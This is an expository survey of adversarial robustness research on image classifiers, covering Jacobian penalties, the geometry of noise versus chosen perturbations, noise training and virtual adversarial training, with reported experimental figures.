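The first direct test of these methods against adversarial examples came a year after their discovery. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, borrowed a penalty from the contractive auto-encoder. Training keeps the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of this auto-encoder's compressed code small, so that the code changes little when the input does. Gu and Rigazio wanted to apply the same idea to a whole classifier:

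loss + λ · ‖∂(outputs)/∂(pixels)‖

They judged this too expensive to compute and penalised each layer separately instead. Writing hⱼ for the values in layer j, with h₀ for the pixels, the penalty became

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Each term takes little compute, because the Jacobian of one layer is its weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the corresponding unit's activation function.

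The layer-by-layer approximation is stricter than the original penalty. In the earlier example, two layers stretch and shrink opposite inputs by a factor of 10. Each layer has a Frobenius norm of about 10, but together they return their input unchanged and have a norm of only 1.4. A layer-by-layer penalty would heavily penalize this harmless pair. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that such a penalty limits what the network can learn. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) repeat the criticism in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* and cite later authors who found that the layer-wise version lowered accuracy on clean data and made networks only marginally more robust. Researchers still develop such penalties. *DREG* (2026) proposes one that also accounts for how sensitive each unit's activation function is at its current input.

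Gu and Rigazio worked with MNIST digits and used the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, in which a constant c weights the perturbation's size. They chose one value of c for each network instead of tuning it for every image, setting it to minimize distortion while at least 99% of the attacks succeeded.

The table shows their results for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Distortion is again the root of the average squared pixel change, so multiplying by 28 gives the L2 length. (The formula in the paper lacks the square root, but without it these perturbations would be almost as long as the digits themselves. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives the typical length of an MNIST picture as about 9.2.)

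| Training | Error on clean test digits | Average adversarial distortion | L2 length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise in the input | 1.8% | 0.095 | 2.7 |
| Gaussian noise in the input and all hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 | 2.8 |
| Layer-wise penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 | 2.9 |
| Layer-wise penalty and input noise | 2.2% | 0.108 | 3.0 |

Every method helped a little. Input noise lengthened the average adversarial perturbation by 9%, the penalty by 17%, and the two together by 24%, while the error on clean digits rose by an eighth to three eighths. The penalty gave similar results on three other networks. It lengthened the average perturbation most for a network with hidden layers of 100 units, from 0.084 to 0.107, and least for one built on an auto-encoder, from 0.098 to 0.106. For a convolutional network, the average rose from 0.095 to 0.106.

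The attack still fooled the penalised networks on every digit, but this counts less against the penalty because the attack had no fixed limit on the size of its perturbations. Gu and Rigazio argued that some perturbation will always change the answer, and that a defence should be judged by how large and noticeable that perturbation has to be. By that standard, a gain of 24% is small.

The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, which gives a length of about 2.8 over 784 pixels. This is longer than the average perturbation that fooled the ordinary network, and it is doubtful whether Bishop's expansion holds at that size. Along any one fixed direction, however, the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.1.

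Szegedy and colleagues tuned c for each picture and needed distortions of only about 0.06 for similar networks, compared with 0.087 here without that tuning. The networks were not identical, but the tuning probably accounts for some of the gap, which is larger than the gain from any of the defences. A more careful search might have shrunk the differences in the table or changed their order. Gu and Rigazio also gave no error bars, so the difference between 0.099 and 0.102 may be chance. They never ran the full penalty, so their results do not show how well it works, let alone how well it would work on photographs.

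### An auto-encoder that repaired only the old attacks

Gu and Rigazio also tried cleaning up each picture before passing it to the classifier. Blurring was the simplest method. A small blur reduced the 200-200-10 network's error on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 47.0% but raised its error on clean digits from 1.6% to 2.5%.

Auto-encoders did far better. Gu and Rigazio trained one to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. With this auto-encoder in front, the same network misclassified only 2.2% of the adversarial digits. An auto-encoder trained on one network's adversarial examples also worked on those made for other networks. The error was at most 9.2% for every pairing among the four networks.

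A denoising auto-encoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise, without any adversarial examples, was nearly as good. With training noise of standard deviation 0.1, it left errors of 4.9% to 11.5%.

Those adversarial examples targeted only the classifier. An auto-encoder followed by a classifier is a deeper network, and an attacker can compute its input gradient in the usual way. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combined network, it failed again on smaller perturbations than before. With the auto-encoder trained on adversarial examples, the average distortion fell from 0.087 to 0.051 for the 200-200-10 classifier and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional one. They report that the denoising auto-encoder had the same weakness, but give no figures.

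Their explanation is that the auto-encoder learned to reconstruct digits without any information about the classifier's task. Its training ensured that it removed particular kinds of perturbation but did not prevent it from magnifying others. The combined Jacobian is the product of the auto-encoder's and the classifier's Jacobians, so any magnification carries through to the scores.

A fair test of a defence has to attack the whole system, with every preprocessing step included in the gradient. Gu and Rigazio's 2.2% error rate on the old adversarial examples would have looked like a nearly complete defence if they had stopped there. They concluded that smoothing has to be part of training the whole network, so they turned to the contractive penalty.

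### Penalties on the full Jacobian

Later researchers made the full penalty affordable. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added it in a second phase of training, after the network had already learned to classify well. They justified it with a bound like the earlier one based on the Lipschitz constant, but with the Jacobian's Frobenius norm in place of L. To first order, the nearest misclassified picture is at a distance of at least

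m / (√2 · ‖J‖)

where m is again the top score's lead over the runner-up. In the two-pixel classifier, m is 0.2 and the norm is 5, so the bound is 0.028, while the true distance is 0.04. As before, rescaling the scores changes the norm and the lead together, so a smaller norm alone does not prove that a network is more robust.

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured distances with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the nearest class boundary as flat and steps towards it. They divided each distance by the length of the picture's pixel vector. The Jacobian penalty raised the average on MNIST from 0.207 to 0.342 but lowered accuracy from 99.08% to 98.44%. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average from 0.012 to 0.034 with no loss of accuracy. These gains are much larger than Gu and Rigazio's, although the attacks differ. The average Jacobian norm on MNIST fell by a factor of 4.4 while the distance rose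 by only two thirds, so part of the fall may reflect smaller scores. The penalty worked best at the original pictures rather than perturbed ones, contrary to the later result of Paknezhad and colleagues. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM and an attack that changes one pixel at a time, but not PGD.

Hoffman and colleagues further reduced the computation needed for the penalty. Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, or a thousand for ImageNet. They instead draw a random unit vector v in the space of scores and compute the gradient of the single number v · (scores) with respect to the pixels. The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals ‖J‖² on average. One random vector per picture gave nearly the same results as the exact calculation, and training on MNIST took only about 1.3 times as long as usual.

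They also used stronger attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation and tunes the constant c separately for each picture. They report that the penalty can typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example without much loss of accuracy. On MNIST it outperformed adversarial training under both attacks, but the comparison gave the penalty an advantage because the adversarial training used FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, whereas PGD could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

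On CIFAR-10 the penalty still helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed when Hoffman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. They suspect that the penalty makes the loss easier to search, so PGD gets closer to the true minimum distance on penalised networks than on others. In a preliminary run on ImageNet, the penalty helped against both attacks but did not visibly help against random noise, although it is supposed to be equivalent to noise training. They suggest that the network already tolerated noise well.

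Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to adversarial training. The loss gradient is at most √2 times as long as the steepest slope of the scores, and that slope is at most the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, ‖J‖. So, to first order, an L2 attack of radius ε can raise the loss by at most √2 · ε · ‖J‖. They tested the penalty on a small network trained on only 1,000 digits. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack of L2 radius 0.5 rose from 69.2% to 87.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.6%. But that radius is only about a fifth of the average distance at which Gu and Rigazio's ordinary network failed.

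The gains shrink on harder images. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) compared several Jacobian penalties on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in a hundred classes. With the Frobenius penalty, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 13.3% under PGD but fell from 24.4% to 23.5% under FGSM. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 20.2% to 20.7%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed, so a heavier penalty might have achieved more. But their PGD attack took only two steps, and a longer one could only have lowered these figures.

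## Why networks tolerate random noise but not chosen perturbations

Noise training and Jacobian penalties made digit classifiers only modestly harder to fool. Random noise is a weak substitute for an attacker because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. The same geometry also supports a more hopeful view that errors on noisy inputs and adversarial examples have the same cause, and that noise training falls short only because it leaves too many errors on noisy inputs.

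### How far a random step has to go

Suppose that the boundary between two classes is flat near a picture and lies at distance D. An attacker moves straight towards it, along the direction n perpendicular to the boundary, and crosses after a distance of D. A random step makes progress only to the extent that it happens to point along n. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, and in a random direction all d of them have the same average, 1/d. The component along n is therefore typically about 1/√d, so the random direction is nearly perpendicular to n. To cross the boundary, the step has to be about this long:

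√d · D

The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Along half of all random lines through the image, the boundary is more than 1.5√d times as far away as its nearest point, and along one line in twenty it is more than 16√d times as far.

The 2013 MNIST results are roughly what flat decision boundaries would produce. Noise about 17 times as long as the chosen perturbations gave an error rate of 49%. About 5% of such noise samples would cross a single flat boundary, and at most 42% would cross any of nine such boundaries, one for each wrong digit.

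### Attacks within a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the rule to an attacker who looks for the shortest successful perturbation within a randomly chosen k-dimensional subspace. With k = 1 this is random noise, and with k = d it is an ordinary attack.

For a flat boundary, the attacker does best to move along the part of n that lies in the subspace. If that part has length p, crossing takes a distance of D/p. Since p² averages k/d, the distance is about

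√(d/k) · D

The larger k is, the less p² deviates from its average. For ten classes and k = 250, the theorem implies that the distance is between 0.85 and 1.22 times this value with probability at least 97.8%.

An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one, which may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues built one perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", using one dimension for every 228 in the picture. A network classified the altered photograph as "pineapple", although it looked the same as the original.

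The theorem also covers curved boundaries, provided they don't bend too sharply. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bend by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. This radius must be at least about 5 · (d/k) times D, which is 500 times D for k = d/100 and more than 750,000 times D for purely random noise on ImageNet. They could not measure the radius in a trained network, so they plotted two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these slices looked nearly flat except where two of them met.

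Direct measurements are better evidence. Fawzi and colleagues averaged the ratio of measured to predicted distance over 1,000 images for two small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as k fell from a quarter of d to a hundredth of d. All the tested values of k were well above 1, and the theorem's condition is hardest to meet at k = 1.

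The result is compatible with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the gradient changes a great deal on the way to an adversarial example. A network's scores can be nonlinear even if the boundary, where two scores tie, is nearly flat.

Later measurements extended the rule to other norms. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD attacks on three networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and restricted the perturbations to random k-dimensional subspaces of the d-dimensional input space. Under an L2 limit of ε, the success rate depended only on ε · √(k/d), which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues. Under an L-infinity limit, it depended on ε · k/d. So an attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixels needs an L2 limit about 3.2 times as large, or an L-infinity limit ten times as large, to match the success rate of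 an attacker who can change them all.

The difference arises because the effect of an L-infinity attack depends on the gradient's L1 norm, the dual of L-infinity, while the effect of an L2 attack depends on its L2 norm. Restricting the attacker to a tenth of the pixels shrinks the L1 norm about tenfold, but shrinks the L2 norm only by a factor of √10. Godfrey and colleagues interpret the close fit as evidence that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions.

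### From an error rate in noise to a distance

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the same geometry in the other direction. They used a classifier's error rate in noise to calculate how close the nearest error should be.

Take a flat boundary at distance D again and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel. Only the noise's component along n matters. That component is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and because n has length 1, it is itself normal with standard deviation s. The noisy picture crosses the boundary when this component exceeds D. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate is

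μ = Φ(−D/s)

Solving for the distance gives the half-space formula, named after the region beyond a flat boundary:

D = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The same relation underlies the certified radii that randomised smoothing provides.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model with an error rate of 1% in Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, where Φ is the standard normal CDF, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. This distance is the same for any number of input dimensions d, but the typical length of the noise is 0.1√d, which grows with d. In three dimensions that length is 0.17, so a typical noisy copy is closer to the original than the nearest error is. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

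This factor of 24 and the earlier factor of 55 apply to the same boundary at different error rates. Noise 55 times as long as D crosses a flat boundary 16% of the time, and noise 24 times as long crosses it 1% of the time.

The distance to the boundary grows slowly as the error rate falls. At s = 0.1, the boundary is 0.31 away when the error rate is 0.1%, and 0.48 away when it is one in a million. A distance of 0.5, the conventional CIFAR-10 radius, requires an error rate of about one in 3.5 million.

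Ford and colleagues tested whether trained networks follow the formula by measuring, for each test picture, the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They used CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary, noise or adversarial training, and ImageNet Inception v3 models with and without noise training. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most from it, since its errors were farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. Noise training increased the tolerated noise level more than adversarial training did, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

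The agreement is looser for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet panda image, the formula predicted the label "miniature poodle" at 0.246, and PGD reached it at 0.189. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

### What the isoperimetric inequality adds

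The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, doesn't require a flat boundary, but it applies to distances from noisy images, not from the clean original.

Let E be the set of pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and let μ, which is below one half, be the probability that a copy of a given picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s lands in E. If we enlarge E to include every point within a distance ε of it, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all sets with the same μ, a half-space gains the least probability. For a half-space, the probability grows from μ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and it reaches one half when ε = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ). Any other error set with the same μ reaches one half at that distance or sooner, so at least half of all noisy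 copies lie within that distance of an error.

This is the same expression as before, so a classifier with a 1% error rate at s = 0.1 has an error within 0.23 of the median noisy copy. But that noisy copy is about 5.5 away from the clean picture, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the clean picture is from an error. For example, a classifier could be wrong everywhere beyond a plane 0.23 from the clean picture, except that it answers correctly everywhere within 3 of that picture. Almost all noisy copies are farther away than 3, so the error rate in noise is still 1%.

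Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and used 200 steps of PGD to search for the error nearest to each copy. For all five networks, the median distances to these errors were already close to the theoretical maximum. The networks could therefore become much more robust around noisy pictures only by making fewer errors in noise.

An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations of clean digits, but in Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 it classifies only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes to a clean digit but not large random ones. Ford and colleagues treat the network as an exception to their linearity assumption.

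### What training on noise achieved

For noise training, Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each picture at a level drawn between zero and a fixed maximum. They then tested the networks on a standard benchmark of common image corruptions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
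| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Impulse noise (stray black or white pixels) | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |

Noise training greatly improved accuracy under other kinds of noise but seriously reduced it under fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4% even with the weaker training noise. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet on a smaller scale, where noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it under fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Noise training moderately improved robustness to small chosen perturbations, but adversarial training improved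 it more.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) traces the losses to spatial frequency, the scale on which brightness varies across a picture. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies, which are the broad, gradual variations. Noise training and adversarial training both make networks much less sensitive to high-frequency changes and more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but the fine detail in photographs is faint, so noise probably obscures it first and leaves the network to rely on broad patterns. A penalty that treats all directions alike can therefore have very unequal effects across frequencies.

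The networks misclassified many new images even in the noise they had trained on. The half-space formula gives the highest error rate at which a flat boundary would still be 0.5 away, and the table compares that rate with the networks' accuracy.

| Noise level s | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures | Test error | Error rate allowed for D = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
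| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 1 in 76 billion |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 1 in 2,300 (0.04%) |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 1 in 44 (2.3%) |

At s = 0.15, the network almost meets the requirement on its training pictures but misses it by a factor of about 500 on test pictures. A few very hard pictures don't account for the gap. When a network was trained and tested at s = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the decision boundary were flat, an error rate that high would put it at most 0.31 from the picture.

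### One problem or two

Ford and colleagues argue that research on noise and research on adversarial examples address essentially the same problem. On this view, an adversarial example is the point nearest the original input in an error region that random noise also hits. In several two-dimensional slices, an error found by noise and one found by PGD lie in the same connected region, although other slices show two different wrong classes. If the view is right, noise training fails because the error rate in noise remains too high, and a method that brought that rate close enough to zero would also remove the nearby errors.

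Ford and colleagues also propose measuring accuracy in noise as a quick check for gradient masking. They tested several published ImageNet defences already known to mask gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

If networks are vulnerable to chosen perturbations because they are not accurate enough on noisy inputs, training with noise should work well on a task with unlimited, perfectly labelled data. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces such a task, called Squiggles. Each picture is 60 × 60 pixels and shows a curve, and the classifier must say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of parameters and computes the correct label. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as ImageNet contains, without repeating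 any.

The network classified 98.75% of new images correctly, but PGD perturbations within an L2 radius of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. After training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

Kindermans and Staats measured each picture's difficulty by changing the curve's parameters until the true label changed. The attack worked against the ordinary network on almost any picture, including ones with an obvious crossing. It worked against the noise-trained network mainly on curves close to the true dividing line, where a person might also hesitate. The noise-trained network's test errors without an attack were on similar curves.

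The half-space formula helps explain the success. With s = 0.08, a flat boundary stays at least 0.15 away as long as the error rate in noise is below 3%. CIFAR-10 at s = 0.15 required a much lower error rate, 0.04%, although the input dimensions are similar (3,600 for Squiggles and 3,072 for CIFAR-10). The success thus comes partly from the small attack radius and partly from the abundant data. With only about 33,000 training pictures, the ordinary network reached 89.35% accuracy even on unaltered curves.

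The defence was weaker at higher resolution. On pictures of 120 × 120 pixels, the same change per pixel has twice the L2 length, 0.30, and accuracy under attack was 88.52%. Noise of a given strength per pixel also gets longer, but its component along any one direction does not grow. At s = 0.08, a boundary 0.30 away corresponds to an error rate under noise of only about 0.009%. Kindermans and Staats expect more and cleaner data to make noise training somewhat more effective on photographs, but they expect adversarial examples to remain.

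Recent tests on photographs show that a classifier can be accurate under random noise and still fail against chosen perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets, measuring how often each model's correct classifications stayed correct under random changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on such noise stayed correct 99.12% of the time, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. With adversarial training, the figures were 99.63% and 46.34%. Across the benchmark, adversarial training generally improved robustness to noise as well, while training on noise gave almost no protection against strong attacks.

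This doesn't refute Ford and colleagues, because the training noise was very weak. Uniform noise of up to ε per pixel has a standard deviation of ε/√3. In a linear model with weights of equal size, an L-infinity attack of the same ε moves the score √(3d) times as far as the noise typically does, which is 96 times for CIFAR-10. A network with a flat decision boundary can therefore make almost no errors under this noise and still fail under every attack.

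A later result is harder to reconcile with the idea that errors in noise and vulnerability to attack are a single problem. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under random perturbations of scale 0.1. The ordinary network was right 49.82% of the time, one trained with FGSM 88.88%, and one trained with PGD 95.26%. Under a PGD attack, the FGSM-trained network scored 0.01% and the PGD-trained one 45.80%. FGSM training had removed most of the errors in noise but left the network open to attack, so this network would have passed the proposed check for gradient masking. These results show that accuracy in noise can improve greatly without any measurable improvement against an attacker. They are averages over many images, so they don't rule out a close link, for each image, between the error rate in noise and the distance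 to the nearest error.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, using linear regression on Gaussian data. If the model only has to withstand all but a small fixed share of random perturbations, the accuracy it must give up shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, however small that share is. The loss of accuracy from withstanding the worst perturbation does not vanish. In high dimensions, a model can therefore meet almost any such requirement for random noise with hardly any change to its weights, and it stays nearly as sensitive as before in its most sensitive direction.

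## Smoothing the most sensitive direction instead of all directions

If noise training falls short because random perturbations miss the sensitive direction, a penalty on that direction should work better than an otherwise identical penalty on random directions. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared two such penalties, which measure the same kind of change in the network's output and differ only in how they choose the perturbation. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed the penalty on the most sensitive direction.

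### One penalty, two choices of perturbation

Both penalties compare the network's prediction for a picture x with its prediction for a perturbed copy x + r. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(r) = Σ p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p(y | x + r) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to class y, and the sum runs over all classes. D is zero if the two predictions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

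Random perturbation training draws r at random from all perturbations of length ε. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) instead looks for the perturbation of length at most ε that makes D largest. Either way, training minimises

loss on labelled pictures + α · average of D(r)

D compares the network's predictions only with each other, so it doesn't depend on the correct label. An ordinary attack raises the loss, so it needs that label. VAT uses the network's current prediction instead, which is why Miyato and colleagues call the perturbation "virtually" adversarial.

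The average of D can therefore include unlabelled pictures. The penalty discourages abrupt changes in the prediction around each one, which pushes class boundaries away from places where pictures are common. In a two-dimensional demonstration with 8 labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, this spread each label through its whole cluster. But the penalty also stabilises wrong predictions, and unlabelled pictures have no labels to correct them directly. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) applies similar reasoning to defence against attacks, since robustness depends on how smooth a classifier is around natural images, and measuring that takes no labels.

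### Finding the direction with one extra gradient

FGSM finds its direction by differentiating the loss at the original picture. The same step fails for D. Since D is zero at r = 0 and never negative, r = 0 is a minimum, and the first derivative there is zero. The leading term is of second order:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. A step of length ε along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ gives D ≈ ½ε²λ, so the most damaging small perturbation lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁.

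For a CIFAR-10 picture H has more than nine million entries, so computing its eigenvectors directly would take far too long. Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which multiplies a vector by H, rescales it and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector's component along an eigenvector by that eigenvalue, so the vector turns towards the leading eigenvector. The method never needs H itself, because the gradient of D a tiny distance ξ along a direction v is approximately ξHv. One training step works as follows:

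1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 for each picture.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the perturbation at r = ξv, with ξ = 0.000001.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as r.
4. Update the weights to reduce the labelled loss plus α times D(r), treating r and the prediction for the clean picture as fixed.

For the earlier two-pixel classifier, with scores 3x₁ and 4x₂, H at the picture (0.6, 0.4) is 0.2475 times the matrix with rows (9, −12) and (−12, 16). Starting from v = (1, 0), one multiplication by H gives a multiple of (3, −4), which is the leading eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is 6.19, so a step of length 0.05 along it should give a divergence of 0.0077. A step of that length in the direction (−3, 4) changes the answer to "dog" and gives an actual divergence of 0.0078.

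The opposite step, along (3, −4), makes the network more confident that the picture shows a cat. To second order, D is the same for r and −r, so the random start determines which of the two VAT uses. An attacker who knows the label would always choose the harmful one. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes VAT's perturbations as "somewhere between random and adversarial".

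A single power iteration was enough in the experiments too. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that λ₁ was much larger than the next eigenvalue. The small number of classes is another reason one iteration was enough. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 have only nine independent ways to vary, so H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. The first multiplication by H therefore removes the part of the random starting vector that lies in the other 3,063 or more directions. Miyato and colleagues caution that one iteration may be too few for other data or networks. With one iteration, VAT takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

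### Trace against largest eigenvalue

At a small radius, the two penalties depend on H in different ways. In a random perturbation of length ε, each squared component averages ε²/d and products of different components average to zero. Only the diagonal entries of H survive the averaging, and their sum is the trace of H:

- random perturbation training: average of D ≈ ε² · trace(H) / (2d)
- VAT: maximum of D ≈ ε² · λ₁ / 2

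The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so it equals λ₁ if the network is sensitive in only one direction and 9λ₁ if it is equally sensitive in nine. At equal radius and weight, VAT's penalty is therefore between 341 (3,072/9) and 3,072 times as large as the random penalty on CIFAR-10, and between 87 and 784 times as large on MNIST.

A larger weight on the random penalty could make up for most of this factor of several hundred. In this approximation, multiplying the penalty by d turns it into ε² · trace(H)/2, which is never smaller than VAT's penalty.

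The trace penalty sums all the eigenvalues with equal weight, just as the Frobenius penalty sums the squared singular values of the Jacobian. Scaling the whole penalty up or down does not change the relative weights of the eigenvalues. Some of the sensitivity that the trace penalizes is useful, because a network has to respond to some changes in its input to tell the classes apart. VAT penalizes only the direction with the largest eigenvalue, until another direction's eigenvalue becomes the largest. With ten classes, the trace is at most nine times the largest eigenvalue.

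Another way to strengthen the random penalty is to enlarge its radius. Since the penalty grows with ε², the radius on MNIST would have to be between 9 and 28 times as large as VAT's. For a VAT radius of 2.0, the random perturbations would have a length of 19 to 56, while a typical digit has a length of about 9. Noise that large would obscure the digit, and the second-order formula would already fail at much smaller radii.

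### Test errors and a control for noisy gradients

The table compares error rates on clean test pictures. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Where only some of the training pictures were labeled, both methods also used the rest without labels.

| Data | Labelled pictures | No penalty | Random perturbations | VAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
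| MNIST | 1,000 | not reported | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |

VAT had the lower error in every comparison, although with 1,000 MNIST labels the gap was smaller than the variation between runs of the random penalty. With all the labels, the random penalty achieved 57% of VAT's improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. VAT's advantage was greatest with 100 MNIST labels, where the network had to learn almost everything from unlabelled digits.

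On MNIST with full labels, VAT also did slightly better than adversarial training, which had a test error of 0.71% with L2 perturbations and 0.79% with L-infinity perturbations. Using the correct label to choose the perturbation therefore gave no advantage on clean digits.

The table compares each method at its best. For MNIST with full labels, Miyato and colleagues searched radii from 1 to 50 for random perturbations and from 0.05 to 5 for VAT. The factor of several hundred applies at equal radius, so it does not translate directly into the differences in the table.

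Miyato and colleagues also considered whether the gap could come from noisier weight updates, since random perturbations differ from one training step to the next. On MNIST, the noise relative to the average update was up to three times as large for random perturbations as for VAT. To compensate, they averaged the gradient over nine random perturbations per update, which reduces the noise from the perturbations by a factor of three. They also tuned the weight of the random penalty to 7, while VAT kept a weight of 1. Both methods used a radius of 2.0.

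The network trained with the random method still had a higher error on clean digits and was more sensitive to VAT's perturbations, so noisy updates don't explain the whole gap.

The control is less conclusive about the weight. By the small-radius formula, a weight of 7 still leaves the random penalty between 12 and 112 times weaker than VAT's. But 7 was the best weight found, so increasing it apparently stopped helping well before the two penalties were equal. The formula is also unreliable at this radius, because a perturbation of length 2.0 is larger than Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool similar networks. The test covered only MNIST, so it doesn't show how the random penalty would perform on photographs with the same tuning.

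### Accuracy, robustness and the size of the ball

Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted to lower the error on clean images, and others used VAT for the same purpose. For example, *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks For Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) added the VAT penalty to ladder networks, which also learn by reconstructing noisy inputs and had beaten VAT on MNIST.

Their evidence on robustness is thinner. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT, generated VAT-style perturbations from each, and tested both networks on both sets. At a radius of around 1, which badly degraded the images but left them recognisable to people, the VAT-trained network made far fewer errors. It also resisted perturbations made for the other network. However, the test used the kind of perturbation VAT trains on, not PGD or another strong attack. The manual for the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*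 (2018), a software library of attacks and defences, includes VAT's perturbation but notes that it is meant to make training smoother, not to cause misclassification.

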